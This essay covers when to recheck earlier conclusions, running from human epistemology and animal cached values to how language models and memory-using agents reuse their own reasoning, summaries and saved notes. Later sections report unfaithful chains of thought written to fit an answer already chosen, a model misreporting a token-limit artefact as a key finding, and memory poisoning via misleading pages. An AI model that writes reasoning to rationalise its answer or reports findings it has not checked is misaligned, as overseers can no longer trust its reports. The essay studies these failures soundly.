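But her estimate could be too high or too low. Suppose she thinks the chance of an error in the lemma is equally likely to be 1% or 3%. The average is still 2%, so she should remain 98% confident in the lemma. Her doubt about the estimate matters only because it might change what she does. At 3%, the first check is worth 26 minutes, and she should make it. At 1%, it is worth 8 minutes, and she would save 2 minutes by skipping it. Since the two are equally likely, finding out which is right would save her about one minute on average.

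She should therefore spend at most a minute investigating her own reliability before deciding whether to check the lemma. Investigating how well she judges her reliability could only help with the same decision, so it isn't worth more than a minute either. The regress could continue indefinitely, but further investigation would soon take more time than it could save.

Hume thought people keep their beliefs because the mind can't follow such reflections with much force after the first step or two. Given these figures, a careful reasoner would choose to stop at about the same point.

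A sceptic could still ask why she should accept 2%, or even a range from 1% to 3%. She can use the rule to decide what to do with her estimates, but not to show that they are sound. Still, if she had no idea whether the chance of error was 2% or 60%, she would have a strong reason to check the lemma, but not to stop believing everything. Calculating each time would also take effort, so she could instead make a habit of checking once, carefully, anything that many other results depend on.

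### Checking what one already knows

The student is 98% confident in the lemma and has a sound proof of it, so she may well know that it is true. Some philosophers doubt that she can then reasonably check it. Jane Friedman suggested in 2017 that someone who knows the answer to a question should not be inquiring into it. In *Checking Again* (2019), she discusses people who keep going back to the stove because they are really trying to find out whether it is off, not out of habit. The tenth check seems wrong, but it is hard to say which rule of good reasoning it breaks, since the person is gathering more evidence and believing what it supports.

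The recheck rule suggests that the fault is practical, because after several good looks at the stove, another could hardly make any difference and would still take time. Under the same rule, a first or second look can be worthwhile when a mistake would be disastrous. Jessica Brown described a surgeon who knows which kidney to remove but rechecks the patient's chart before operating, as most patients would want.

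Woodard (2022), in *Why Double-Check?*, argues that a person can know something and rationally double-check it at the same time, because checking can give her more than knowledge, such as certainty or a more resilient belief. The student's numbers show how much resilience one check can add. Suppose she later hears an objection that is ten times as likely to come up if the lemma is false as if it is true. Her confidence would fall from 98% to about 83% if she had not checked the proof, but only from 99.8% to about 98% if she had checked it and it had passed.

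It seems simpler to say, as Woodard would, that the student knows the lemma and has good reason to check it than to say that needing to check shows she no longer knows it. On some views, whether someone knows a thing depends partly on how much is at stake, so the student could lose her knowledge of the lemma merely because thirty more results came to depend on it, though her proof and confidence had not changed. Woodard also appeals to how people talk, and it does sound natural to say "I know it's locked, but I'll double-check."

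A remaining puzzle is how anyone can seriously inquire into something she already takes as settled. Weatherson (2024), in *Inquiry*, answers that a person may deliberately set aside some of what she knows for an inquiry. The student can do this by going through Monday's proof without assuming the lemma is true.

Sometimes a person seems obliged to check an earlier conclusion. If the student learns that she was feverish on Monday, she has evidence about her reasoning but none about prime numbers. Palmira argues in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Duty to Double-Check* that whenever someone acquires evidence of this kind, she ought to double-check, and that this explains why she may not simply carry on believing as before. As advice about how to spend time, that rule is too strong. Even if the fever raised the chance of an error in a lemma to 20%, she should not spend 10 minutes checking it if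 an error would waste only 10 minutes. She could lower her confidence in the lemma without checking it.

### Cached answers in animals and people

Animals also have to choose between reusing an old result and working it out again. In a standard experiment, rats learn to press a lever for food. The researchers then make the food unattractive, for example by pairing it with illness, and test whether the rats still press the lever when no food comes out. Moderately trained rats press it much less, but extensively trained rats often keep pressing even though they will no longer eat the food.

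Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed an explanation in 2005, in which the brain has two ways to evaluate an action. It can predict what the action will lead to and how good that outcome is now, or it can look up a cached value, a single number that sums up how well the action has turned out in the past. The cached value is quick to use, but it doesn't include why pressing the lever was good. When the food loses its appeal, the cached value is no longer supported, like the student's lemma after the lecturer withdraws his fact, but it stays the same until the rat has pressed the lever and been disappointed.

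Daw, Niv and Dayan suggested that the brain relies on whichever method is less uncertain at the time. Thinking ahead makes better use of limited experience, but a long chain of predictions introduces errors. Cached values start out unreliable and improve with practice, which would explain why extensive training makes rats slow to adjust. Their simulations reproduced the main patterns in earlier experiments. In their model, as in the recheck rule, the choice depends on how likely each answer is to be wrong, but the model does not weigh the harm from a mistake against the effort of thinking.

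In *Remembrance of Inferences Past* (2018), Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues looked for similar reuse in human reasoning. They asked people pairs of questions about scenes, such as how probable it was that a scene contained an object whose name started with a certain letter. Some versions of the first question mentioned likely examples and others mentioned unlikely ones, which changed people's estimates. The wording also affected answers to the second question, but only when the two questions were related. People were apparently reusing part of their earlier work, including the bias the examples had introduced.

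Dasgupta and colleagues also gave some participants an extra mental task to do at the same time. The results suggested that people had kept a summary of their first answer rather than all the possibilities they had considered. Keeping only a summary makes the second question easier, but it means people can't later remove the influence of a misleading example.

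## How language models use their own earlier reasoning steps

When a language model writes out a chain of thought, every step stays in its input while it works towards an answer, so it can go back over its earlier work, which people who keep only a summary of theirs can't do.

### From one token to the next

Suppose a model working out 17 × 24 has written "17 × 20 = 340", "17 × 4 = 68" and "340 + 68 =". To choose the next token, it turns each token so far, including those in the question, into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads add information from earlier tokens to the lists for later ones, so the list for the last equals sign can include information from "340" and "68". The final layer gives a probability for each possible next token, and "408" should be the most likely.

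If the first line had been "17 × 20 = 350", the model would have followed the same procedure and might well have written "418". The text doesn't show which figures the model has checked. Writing "checked" beside a line wouldn't be reliable evidence, because the model could also write it beside a mistake, as the student could with "proved". Lean, by contrast, makes a theorem available to later proofs only after the kernel has accepted it.

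Within a single chain of reasoning, a language model's internal state depends only on the text so far. A model that has just written a step is therefore in the same state as a copy that reads the step in a transcript, and has no private memory of having written it. Researchers can use this to insert a wrong line and see what the model does next, as if it had written the line itself.

A model's activations can still carry information about errors. Chen, Hu and Hong (2025), in *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained simple classifiers on the output of individual attention heads. Some distinguished right steps from wrong ones with up to 85% accuracy. A different model had written the wrong steps, so the classifiers may partly have detected its style. The result still suggests that a model can build on a wrong step even when its activations contain a sign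 of the error, because ordinary text generation makes no special use of that sign.

### What has changed since 2023

In 2023 Muru Zhang and colleagues found that a language model that had made one false claim often made other false claims consistent with it, an effect they called snowballing. Jie Huang and colleagues found that models asked to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback often failed to improve it.

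Since then, developers have trained reasoning models, largely through reinforcement learning that rewards chains ending in the right answer. These models write longer chains and often interrupt themselves to correct a step. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) attributes much of the difference to training data. Tsui put the same error either in a user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. A model corrected a user who said that 1 + 1 is 3, but when its own reply began with that claim, it stopped without correcting it. Across 14 models without reasoning training, accuracy was on average 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's own reply.

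Most of the ordinary training sets that Tsui examined consisted of polished answers, and the median answer contained no word such as "wait" or "however" that might signal a correction. In two large sets written by reasoning models, the median answer contained 30 such words in one set and 170 in the other. Adding "Wait" after the error removed 89.3% of the gap, and reasoning models showed little or no gap even without this addition.

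The result resembles experiments in which people rejected their own arguments when they thought someone else had written them. But the 64.5% figure comes from errors that Tsui planted. When models saw their own uncorrected errors presented as a user's claims, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest.

### When earlier errors cause new ones

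Sinha and colleagues tested whether mistakes in a model's history make further mistakes more likely. They gave models a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a number from −99 to 99. In each turn they named a word and asked for the running total. They then rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier totals was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as accurate if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that previous total was wrong.

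The largest models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. They did worse as the history contained more errors, and larger models were no less susceptible. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will continue an error-filled history with more errors.

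The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models with thinking enabled, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Models that were only prompted to reason step by step still did worse after errors, so writing out steps was not enough. There are two possible explanations, and the experiments don't distinguish between them. Reinforcement learning may train a model to aim for the right answer rather than the most likely continuation. Or it may help that the software deletes each turn's thinking before the next turn, which lets the model start afresh. The thinking text did not refer back to earlier totals, so the models probably avoided the effect by adding up all the numbers again.

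Thinking protects a model less when its history contains a whole wrong argument. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models hard problems together with one or two wrong solutions, mostly from other models, and told them to verify each solution before writing their own. On competition mathematics, most of the models that anyone can download lost around 10 to 20 percentage points. On one set of 10 problems, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell from 52% to 18% and Qwen3-32B's from 65% to 41% when they were given one wrong solution per problem. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed on that set and lost at most about six points on the other three sets.

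Telling the models that the solution was wrong did not restore their accuracy. In a puzzle that involves making 24 from four numbers, their new solutions were closer in structure to the wrong one than solutions they wrote without seeing it. A model can ignore a wrong total by adding again, but a wrong argument also suggests an approach to the problem. This may explain why Qwen3 models withstood wrong totals but not wrong arguments, though the tasks also differed in difficulty.

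*Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that models became more confident after seeing an answer in their context, even an incorrect one. It also reports that when seven open models chose wrongly on a set of hard science questions, they repeated a mistake from the conversation more than 75% of the time. A reasoner who treats a repeated conclusion as new support for itself makes the same error as a student who rereads her proof in the same way and counts that as new evidence.

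### Faulty first steps

Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, studied errors at the start of a reasoning chain. They sampled 64 chains for each of 60 competition problems from two models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B. They cut each chain where the model first wrote "Alternatively" and had the model answer from that first step alone. For the DeepSeek model, final accuracy was 40% lower on average when the first step led to a wrong answer. The gap remained among questions of similar difficulty, but this is only a correlation, and a first step counted as wrong even if it was merely unfinished.

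In another experiment, they took a correct final summary, removed the sentences that revealed the answer, and changed any remaining mention of it by 1 or 10. The model then had to continue from this text as if it were its own first step. Compared with the unaltered text, the changed number cut accuracy from 94.8% to 28.5% for the DeepSeek model and from 71.4% to 37.0% for Qwen3-8B. These losses are large, but a nearly complete solution with a wrong result is not a typical first step. The experiment also compared right openings with wrong ones, not early errors with late ones, so it does not show that errors do more harm at the beginning.

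A third test, closer to ordinary use, has 53 hard problems, each with a flawed first step written by the 7B DeepSeek model. Seven of eight open models lost between 3.7 and 11.4 points of accuracy when they had to continue from the flawed step, and the largest, Qwen3-235B, lost none. Liao and colleagues kept only steps from which two smaller models failed to recover, which should make the test harsher. But even the best model solved only 47.2% of the problems, so the models had less accuracy to lose.

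### Following the last line

A finished chain often ends with a line such as "The answer is 24." *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) tested how much the steps before that line affect the answer of a model that reads the whole chain. Garcia took correct solutions to grade-school word problems, changed only the final answer to a wrong number, and asked models for the answer.

Qwen 2.5-3B, which has about 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network), gave the wrong number 63% of the time. Qwen 2.5-7B gave it every time, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 30% of the time, and Qwen 2.5-32B 1% of the time. However, the 7B test used a stronger version of the wrong line. With the version used for the larger models, Qwen 2.5-7B gave the wrong number 59% of the time, so the drop between 7 and 32 billion parameters is real but less steep.

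A correct last line could also make up for bad reasoning. When Garcia corrupted the steps but left the right answer at the end, Qwen 2.5-3B was correct 95% of the time, compared with 40% when the steps were right and the last line was wrong. The answer's position mattered too, as Qwen 2.5-7B followed the wrong answer only 2% of the time when Garcia moved it to a header above the question.

Qwen 2.5-3B followed a wrong last line in 69% of the reasoning chains it had written itself, which is not significantly different from the 63% for chains it had not written. Garcia tested this only on that model. The result makes sense if a model's only record of writing a chain is the text itself.

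The same model does depend on its steps while it is writing them. When Garcia stopped it after one step and asked for the answer, it was right 2% of the time, compared with 56% after a full chain. Given a finished chain, though, it mostly copies the last line, much as people look at the bottom of the page when asked for the result of a finished calculation. Giving a small model its own solution and asking for the answer again therefore does not check that solution.

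### Whether the written steps are the real grounds

Rereading a chain of thought can reveal a bad reason only if the reason is in the text. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. An unfaithful chain may give a good argument for the answer even though the model reached it another way.

Some evidence comes from experiments in which researchers add a suggested answer to a question and look for cases where the model adopts it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that models trained with reinforcement learning acknowledged relying on the hint less than 20% of the time. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes models that made errors in their written steps but still reached the right answer, which suggests they did some of their reasoning outside the text.

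A chain can also continue after the model has settled on an answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability of various answers after each step. In several families of reasoning models, one answer typically became stable and highly probable well before the end, often in a single step. Stopping there shortened chains by up to 55% with little effect on performance. This is compatible with Garcia's result, since a model can be unable to reach an answer after the first step but settle on it halfway through.

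If the model then writes "let me check" and its answer stays the same, it may have checked and found nothing wrong, or it may have written the words without really checking. We can't tell which from the probabilities alone, but it would help to insert an error before the check to see whether the model catches it.

Chains of thought seem to be more faithful when the model needs them, a conclusion that *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) attributes to two 2025 studies. In the running-sum task, for example, DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four additions in one turn when it didn't write out steps, while its reasoning version, R1, managed more than 100. R1's answers to the longer sums must therefore depend on what it writes. By contrast, a model may already have the answer to 17 × 24 when it starts to explain.

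A chain of reasoning can establish its conclusion even if it is unfaithful, meaning that it misrepresents how the model reached its answer. If a reader checks a model's proof line by line and finds it valid, the theorem follows from its assumptions. Unfaithfulness matters more when the argument falls short of a proof or the reader only skims it, because a model that settles on an answer first may write steps that make the answer look right. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are wrong, and rereading never rejects a right one. If rereading catches 90% of the wrong answers, about 1% of the answers that pass are wrong. If it catches only 30%, because the steps were written to fit the answer, about 7% are wrong.

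### Solving the problem again

Sampling independent solutions is the closest a language model comes to rederiving a result. The software has the model solve the problem several times, each time from the question alone, and takes the most common answer. Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B steadily improved this way, but got worse when it kept revising its own previous attempt. A model that revises its draft is still reading that draft as it judges it, so revision is not an independent check.

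However, voting corrects only a model's occasional slips and reinforces the mistakes it usually makes, because the samples share the model's weaknesses. On a yes-or-no question, the majority of nine independent attempts is right about 73% of the time if each attempt has a 60% chance of being right, but only about 27% of the time if each has a 40% chance.

The attempts also have to start before the error. Sinha and colleagues had a model without thinking vote on each new total, and accuracy barely improved. All the votes in a turn drew on the same history, so they repeated only the latest addition and relied on the earlier totals. The researchers also told models to recheck the previous total in every turn. Gemma3 models did better at first, but the extra text used up their context. Qwen3 models with thinking improved very little and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the recheck.

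### Checking each step

A step verifier checks a step by scoring it, without solving the whole problem again. In *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model could do this without an outside verifier. They left the reasoning model unchanged and trained a small add-on, called a gate, that uses the same network to accept or reject each new step.

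To make training examples, the researchers ran the model many times from successive points in a chain of reasoning and recorded how often it still reached the right answer. They labelled the first step where this rate had clearly fallen by a set fraction from its starting value "reject". They did not label later steps, because the rejected step alone might explain their low rates. They then trained the gate further by rewarding decisions that led to right final answers.

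In use, a step can be up to 2,048 tokens long. If the gate rejects a step, the model tries again from the same point, usually without the rejected text in its context. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of competition problems, along with the number of tokens generated relative to a single chain.

| Method | Qwen3-14B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | gpt-oss-20b | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
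| One chain | 54.5% | 25.1% | 56.7% | 1 |
| Vote among eight chains | 62.4% | 30.2% | 70.6% | 7.34–8.11 |
| Trained gate | 64.6% | 30.5% | 66.8% | 1.21–1.40 |
| Outside step verifier | 56.2% | 24.8% | 56.3% | 1.11–1.14 |
| Random rejection | 54.5% | 20.9% | 60.3% | 1.14–1.26 |

The gate scored 5.4 to 10.1 points higher than a single chain. Rejecting steps at random gained nothing on average, so the benefit comes from choosing which steps to reject, not just from trying again. The outside verifier did little better than a single chain, which shows that the value of a check depends on the quality of the checker. Voting clearly beat the gate only on gpt-oss-20b, where it scored another 3.8 points higher but used almost six times as many tokens. By the recheck rule, the extra tokens are justified only if a wrong answer would do enough harm. These figures exclude the resources used to train the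 gate.

The gate learns which steps make the model less likely to finish correctly. It doesn't test whether a step is true, so it might reject a true step that doesn't help reach the answer. There isn't always a single bad step to find. In one chain, the estimated chance of finishing correctly fell from 89% to 19%, although no change between consecutive steps was large enough to be statistically clear.

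Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, have a model find the first wrong step in its own failed chain of reasoning and restart just before it. This combines a check with a partial rederivation. New attempts were right nearly twice as often when the kept steps were correct, so the method depends heavily on locating the error, which the model does imperfectly. The method is for training, where failed chains can be identified from an answer key. Without one, a model would first have to detect that its reasoning had gone wrong.

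### Changing what the model reads

Some remedies neither check a step nor derive it again. Adding "Wait" or labeling a draft as wrong may prompt a model to check its work, but neither is itself a check. Showing a model only its most recent turns reduced self-conditioning in the running-sum task, but only because each addition needs just the latest total. In a proof, this could hide a step the model still needs, since line 40 may depend on line 3.

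Editing the record can do harm if the error has already had effects elsewhere. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, studied models that continued a task after an earlier model had saved a wrong value. The models got 66% of the remaining items right when a truthful note appeared beside the error, compared with 51% when the note had no content. When the researchers rewrote the history to show that the right value was already in place, the share fell from 50% to 44%.

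## How language-model agents use notes and results saved from earlier sessions

An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by running code, searching the web or sending email. It may work on one job for days and on similar jobs for months. This produces far more text than its context can hold, so the software saves some of the earlier work and gives it back to the model later.

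### Four kinds of reuse

The safest kind of saved result is a cache of computation. If two requests begin with exactly the same text, the software can save the numbers that the model's layers produced for that text the first time and load them the second time. These numbers depend only on the text, so the model continues as if it had recomputed them, apart from tiny rounding differences. The cache reduces computation without changing what the model reads, and using it requires trusting only the software that stores the numbers and matches the texts.

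Other caches store whole answers. When a question resembles an old one, the software returns the old answer without running the model. Suppose someone asks whether a prime that divides a product must divide one of the factors, and the software stores the answer "yes". Another user then asks the same about every whole number greater than 1. The two questions look almost identical, but the right answer to the second is "no". Anyone who accepts a cached answer assumes that it was right, that it is still right, and that the two questions don't differ in a way that matters.

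When a long session fills the context, many agent programs use compaction, in which a model writes a summary that replaces most of the history. The agent then relies on the summary to include what it will need and to contain nothing false.

An agent can keep a lasting store of facts about its user, lessons from earlier jobs, records of past runs or working code. In a later session, it searches the store and adds what it finds to its context. It then relies on each note having been right when it was written, still being true and fitting the present task. The agent doesn't remember writing the note, so the diary model, which Barnett rejects for human memory, describes its position well.

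### What a summary loses and adds

A summary of limited length can't keep everything. *You don't need long context* (2026) gives the example of an agent that must remember a series of coin tosses. A summary of 1,000 binary digits can take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ forms, but 1,001 tosses can come out in 2¹⁰⁰¹ ways, so at least two series must have the same summary. If the agent later needs a toss on which they differ, it can only guess. *KVMem* (2026) makes the same point about ordinary work, where a value in an old file may look unimportant when the model writes the summary but turn out to be critical later.

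*Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that an agent can't detect errors in a summary of its history from the summary alone. *SemaClaw* (2026) points out that these errors compound and become permanent once the original history is gone. The software running the agent can limit the damage by keeping the full history outside the context and letting the agent search it. But according to *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), an agent that doesn't know what the software removed has little reason to look for it. Some programs therefore tell the agent that it is reading a summary.

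Summaries also add unsupported information. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) studied OpenClaw, a widely used agent program, on 90 tasks in simulated apps, with three runs of each. GPT-5.6 Luna did the tasks and wrote the summaries. A second model then judged whether each summary entry had a source in either the apps' output or the previous summary.

| Type of entry | Number | Without a source |
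|---|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | 14,444 | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 4,183 | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 4,270 | 21.0% |
| Open to-dos | 2,600 | 67.7% |
| Pending user requests | 1,384 | 86.1% |

These percentages are upper limits, because the judge tended to miss sources. OpenClaw also calls for plans, which don't need a source. The agent can't tell afterwards which entries report what happened and which the summarising model inferred.

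Min and Chen could trace the cause of 35 failed runs. In 29, the failing action carried out a specific summary entry. Of those entries, 22 had no support in the apps' output and another three contradicted it. The exact share is uncertain because the runs came from only ten scenarios and language models did the tracing. But when each type of failure is counted only once per scenario, 15 of 19 still followed a summary entry.

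### How a misreading becomes a settled fact

In one of these tasks, a user wants today's habit log to repeat yesterday's, "except I did not meditate today". The log has a yes or no for each habit, so the agent should change meditation to "no". When the context filled up, the summarising model misrecorded this as a decision to leave meditation out of the log. In two of three runs, the agent then deleted the line and failed the task, although the user's instruction was still in the context. The third run succeeded despite having the same false entry in its summary.

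At this point the agent could still check its grounds by rereading the instruction. Suppose it instead finishes the job and saves a lesson for later sessions: "Leave out habits the user did not do." The note doesn't include the user's words or the format of the log. In another session next month, the agent takes the note for a rule about how this user likes her logs. By then it has been deleting lines for weeks, so the recent logs contain no entries marked "no". If the agent checks the rule against these logs, they will seem to confirm it, but only because the agent has been following it.

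Deleting the lesson may not get rid of the error. If the agent searches its past runs for new lessons, it will find many in which it left lines out, and it may write the same lesson again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. The lesson shaped the runs that now serve as evidence for it. A truth maintenance system would detect this circularity, but only if the agent had recorded the lesson's influence on those runs.

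Wang and colleagues found associations between earlier and later lessons that fit this account but don't prove that the old lessons caused the new ones. Their comparison of what agents stored is better evidence that keeping lessons can do harm. Agents running on three models practised simulated household chores, online shopping and science experiments for ten rounds, then attempted new tasks. The average success rate was 49.0% for agents that stored only lessons, 53.5% for those that stored only records of past runs, and 49.3% for those that stored both.

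The most successful design, at 59.9%, kept the records, wrote fresh advice from them when a task seemed to need it, and discarded the advice afterwards. When agents kept the advice instead, success fell in all four settings tested, by 3.3 to 28 percentage points.

Edinburgh LCF could safely keep theorems and discard their proofs because its kernel had checked every step. Nothing comparable checks an agent's lessons, so it makes sense to keep the records and draw the lessons from them again. Still, agents with stored lessons did better on average than a standard agent without them, which succeeded only about 41% of the time.

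### Copying past runs

Records of past runs can spread errors too. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, found that when a new task closely resembles a stored one, the agent tends to produce an output similar to the stored one, whether or not that output was right. They tested three agents, mostly with GPT-4o-mini. One writes code to answer questions about hospital records, one plans a car's path and one identifies attacks on networked devices. Each looks up similar past runs before starting a task. The table shows how often the agents succeeded under four policies for adding runs to the store.

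| Runs added to the store | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Those a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Those that matched the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing every run gave the worst results, though the difference was negligible for network attacks. Under this policy the hospital agent was right only 13% of the time, so most of its new records were wrong. To test whether such errors caused the poor results, the researchers replaced the stored outputs that the driving agent retrieved with correct ones. The agent did better immediately, and the improvement grew over time if it had been storing every run or those a language model approved.

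A store can be useful even if it contains many errors. When a language model approved its runs, the hospital agent added 1,781 records but answered only about 750 questions correctly, so more than 1,000 of the new records must have been wrong. Its accuracy was still almost twice what it was with only its starting examples. Perhaps even a program that gives the wrong answer can show how the hospital database is organised.

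### Notes that were once true

A note that was true when the agent saved it may be false by the time the agent reads it in a later session. For *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 scenarios in which a user's later remark undermines an earlier one without explicitly contradicting it. In one example, a user who cycles to work mentions months later that he has broken his leg. For each scenario, the researchers asked directly whether the old fact still held. They also made one request that assumed the old fact, such as asking for a maintenance plan for the bike he rides every day, and another that mentioned neither fact, such as asking for a commuting plan for the week.

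Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the models without a separate memory system, got 55.2% right overall. In scenarios with two remarks about the same thing, such as living in Seattle and then setting up utilities in Portland, it identified the outdated fact 92% of the time when asked directly, but challenged a request that assumed it only 30% of the time. When the connection was indirect, as with the leg and the bicycle, the figures were 69% and 14%.

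The models had the conversation in chronological order, so knowing when each remark was made was not enough to prevent errors. LightMem, the best of five existing memory systems in the test, retrieved the new remark for about three quarters of the direct questions and the requests with a false premise. Even when it retrieved the remark, it got 56% of the direct questions and 99% of the requests wrong.

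Chao and colleagues built a prototype that revises old notes when new information arrives. It searches for notes that the information might affect, even indirectly, and labels each one current, outdated, replaced or uncertain. This raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the improvement came from direct questions and questions with false premises. On requests that mentioned neither the old fact nor the new one, the prototype scored 32% for direct changes and 43% for indirect ones, below Gemini 3.1 Pro's 71% and 55%. Marking a note as outdated therefore doesn't ensure that the agent's advice reflects the change.

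A fixed expiry date takes less work but is cruder. A user's place of birth never changes, while a broken leg can make a note about cycling useless the day after the agent saves it. Expiry can still save space. Xiong and colleagues had the hospital agent delete records it rarely looked up, which cut the store from 1,012 records to 302 with no loss of accuracy. Deleting records that had led to poor results raised accuracy from 38.9% to 42.7%, but this required a reliable measure of the results. When a language model judged the results instead, deleting records this way lowered the network agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%.

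Marking a note as outdated is often better than deleting it, because the user may ask about the past, such as where she used to live. *PACMI* (2026) proposes withdrawing memories according to their sources. In its test, an agent fails if it presents an outdated memory as current, but not if it cites the memory as evidence about the past.

### Recording where a note came from

Min and Chen tested a simple filter in which a judge removes every summary entry that has no source before the agent reads the summary. Across two models and two sets of tasks, the share of tasks the agent solved in all three of its runs rose with the filter by between 2.1 and 8.9 percentage points. The largest gain was from 64.3% to 73.2%, compared with 78.6% for an agent that kept its full history. In the habit log task, the filter removed the false decision and all three runs succeeded.

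Yet entries with a source were correct only slightly more often than those without one (92.2% versus 90.6%). Filtering out entries without a source probably helps because many of them are instructions, which the agent would otherwise carry out. The agent doesn't need these instructions because it still sees the user's original request. If the user gave instructions over many messages, though, the filter might delete the only record of one unless it also treated those messages as sources.

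An outsider can also put false information in an agent's notes. If an agent reads a misleading web page or email and saves its contents, it may mistake the note for its own conclusion in a later session. Such a note has a source, so a filter that only checks for one would keep it. The agent has to record which source the note came from so that it can later treat a stranger's statement as a claim rather than something it has established.

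Errors in an agent's saved examples can do harm quickly. When Xiong and colleagues added random noise to the driving agent's starting examples, its performance dropped rapidly within 500 tasks, even though it saved nothing new. A falsehood planted to influence a single decision, by contrast, might do serious harm without changing average performance.

### Which stored results an agent can test cheaply

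The best policy in the experiment on past runs compared each run with a known answer, which a working agent rarely has. For some tasks, the agent can use a check that is almost as good, such as multiplying two stored factors, submitting a stored proof to Lean's kernel or looking up a price again. It can also rerun saved code with its tests, often within seconds, to catch changes made since it saved the code. Code that still passes its tests may not suit the present task.

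Games also provide a test, because the player finds out how each one ends. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of a board game.

An agent can check a saved note about a user's preferences by asking the user, though this interrupts them. It has no similar way to check a note about which finding matters most or why an earlier attempt failed. A mistaken lesson such as "this approach does not work" is especially hard to correct, because an agent that accepts it stops trying the approach and never sees it succeed.

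Without an outside test, the model has to judge its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts, and they also preferred their own output to better human work. These results suggest that a memory store that accepts whatever the model approves would fill up with first attempts, though Hong did not test memory. In Min and Chen's experiment, letting the model that wrote the summaries also judge their entries gave the best result in one setting, but did worse than leaving the summaries unfiltered in the other three.

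*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in an earlier round of Epoch's tests, models generally did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones. Stored results may therefore be hardest to test in open-ended work, where they are most likely to be wrong.

Even in open-ended work, an agent can sometimes test a conclusion with little effort. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. Repeating a few of the runs with a higher limit would probably have exposed the mistake. If the agent had saved the finding without the settings, it would have had no reason to suspect the token limit in a later session.
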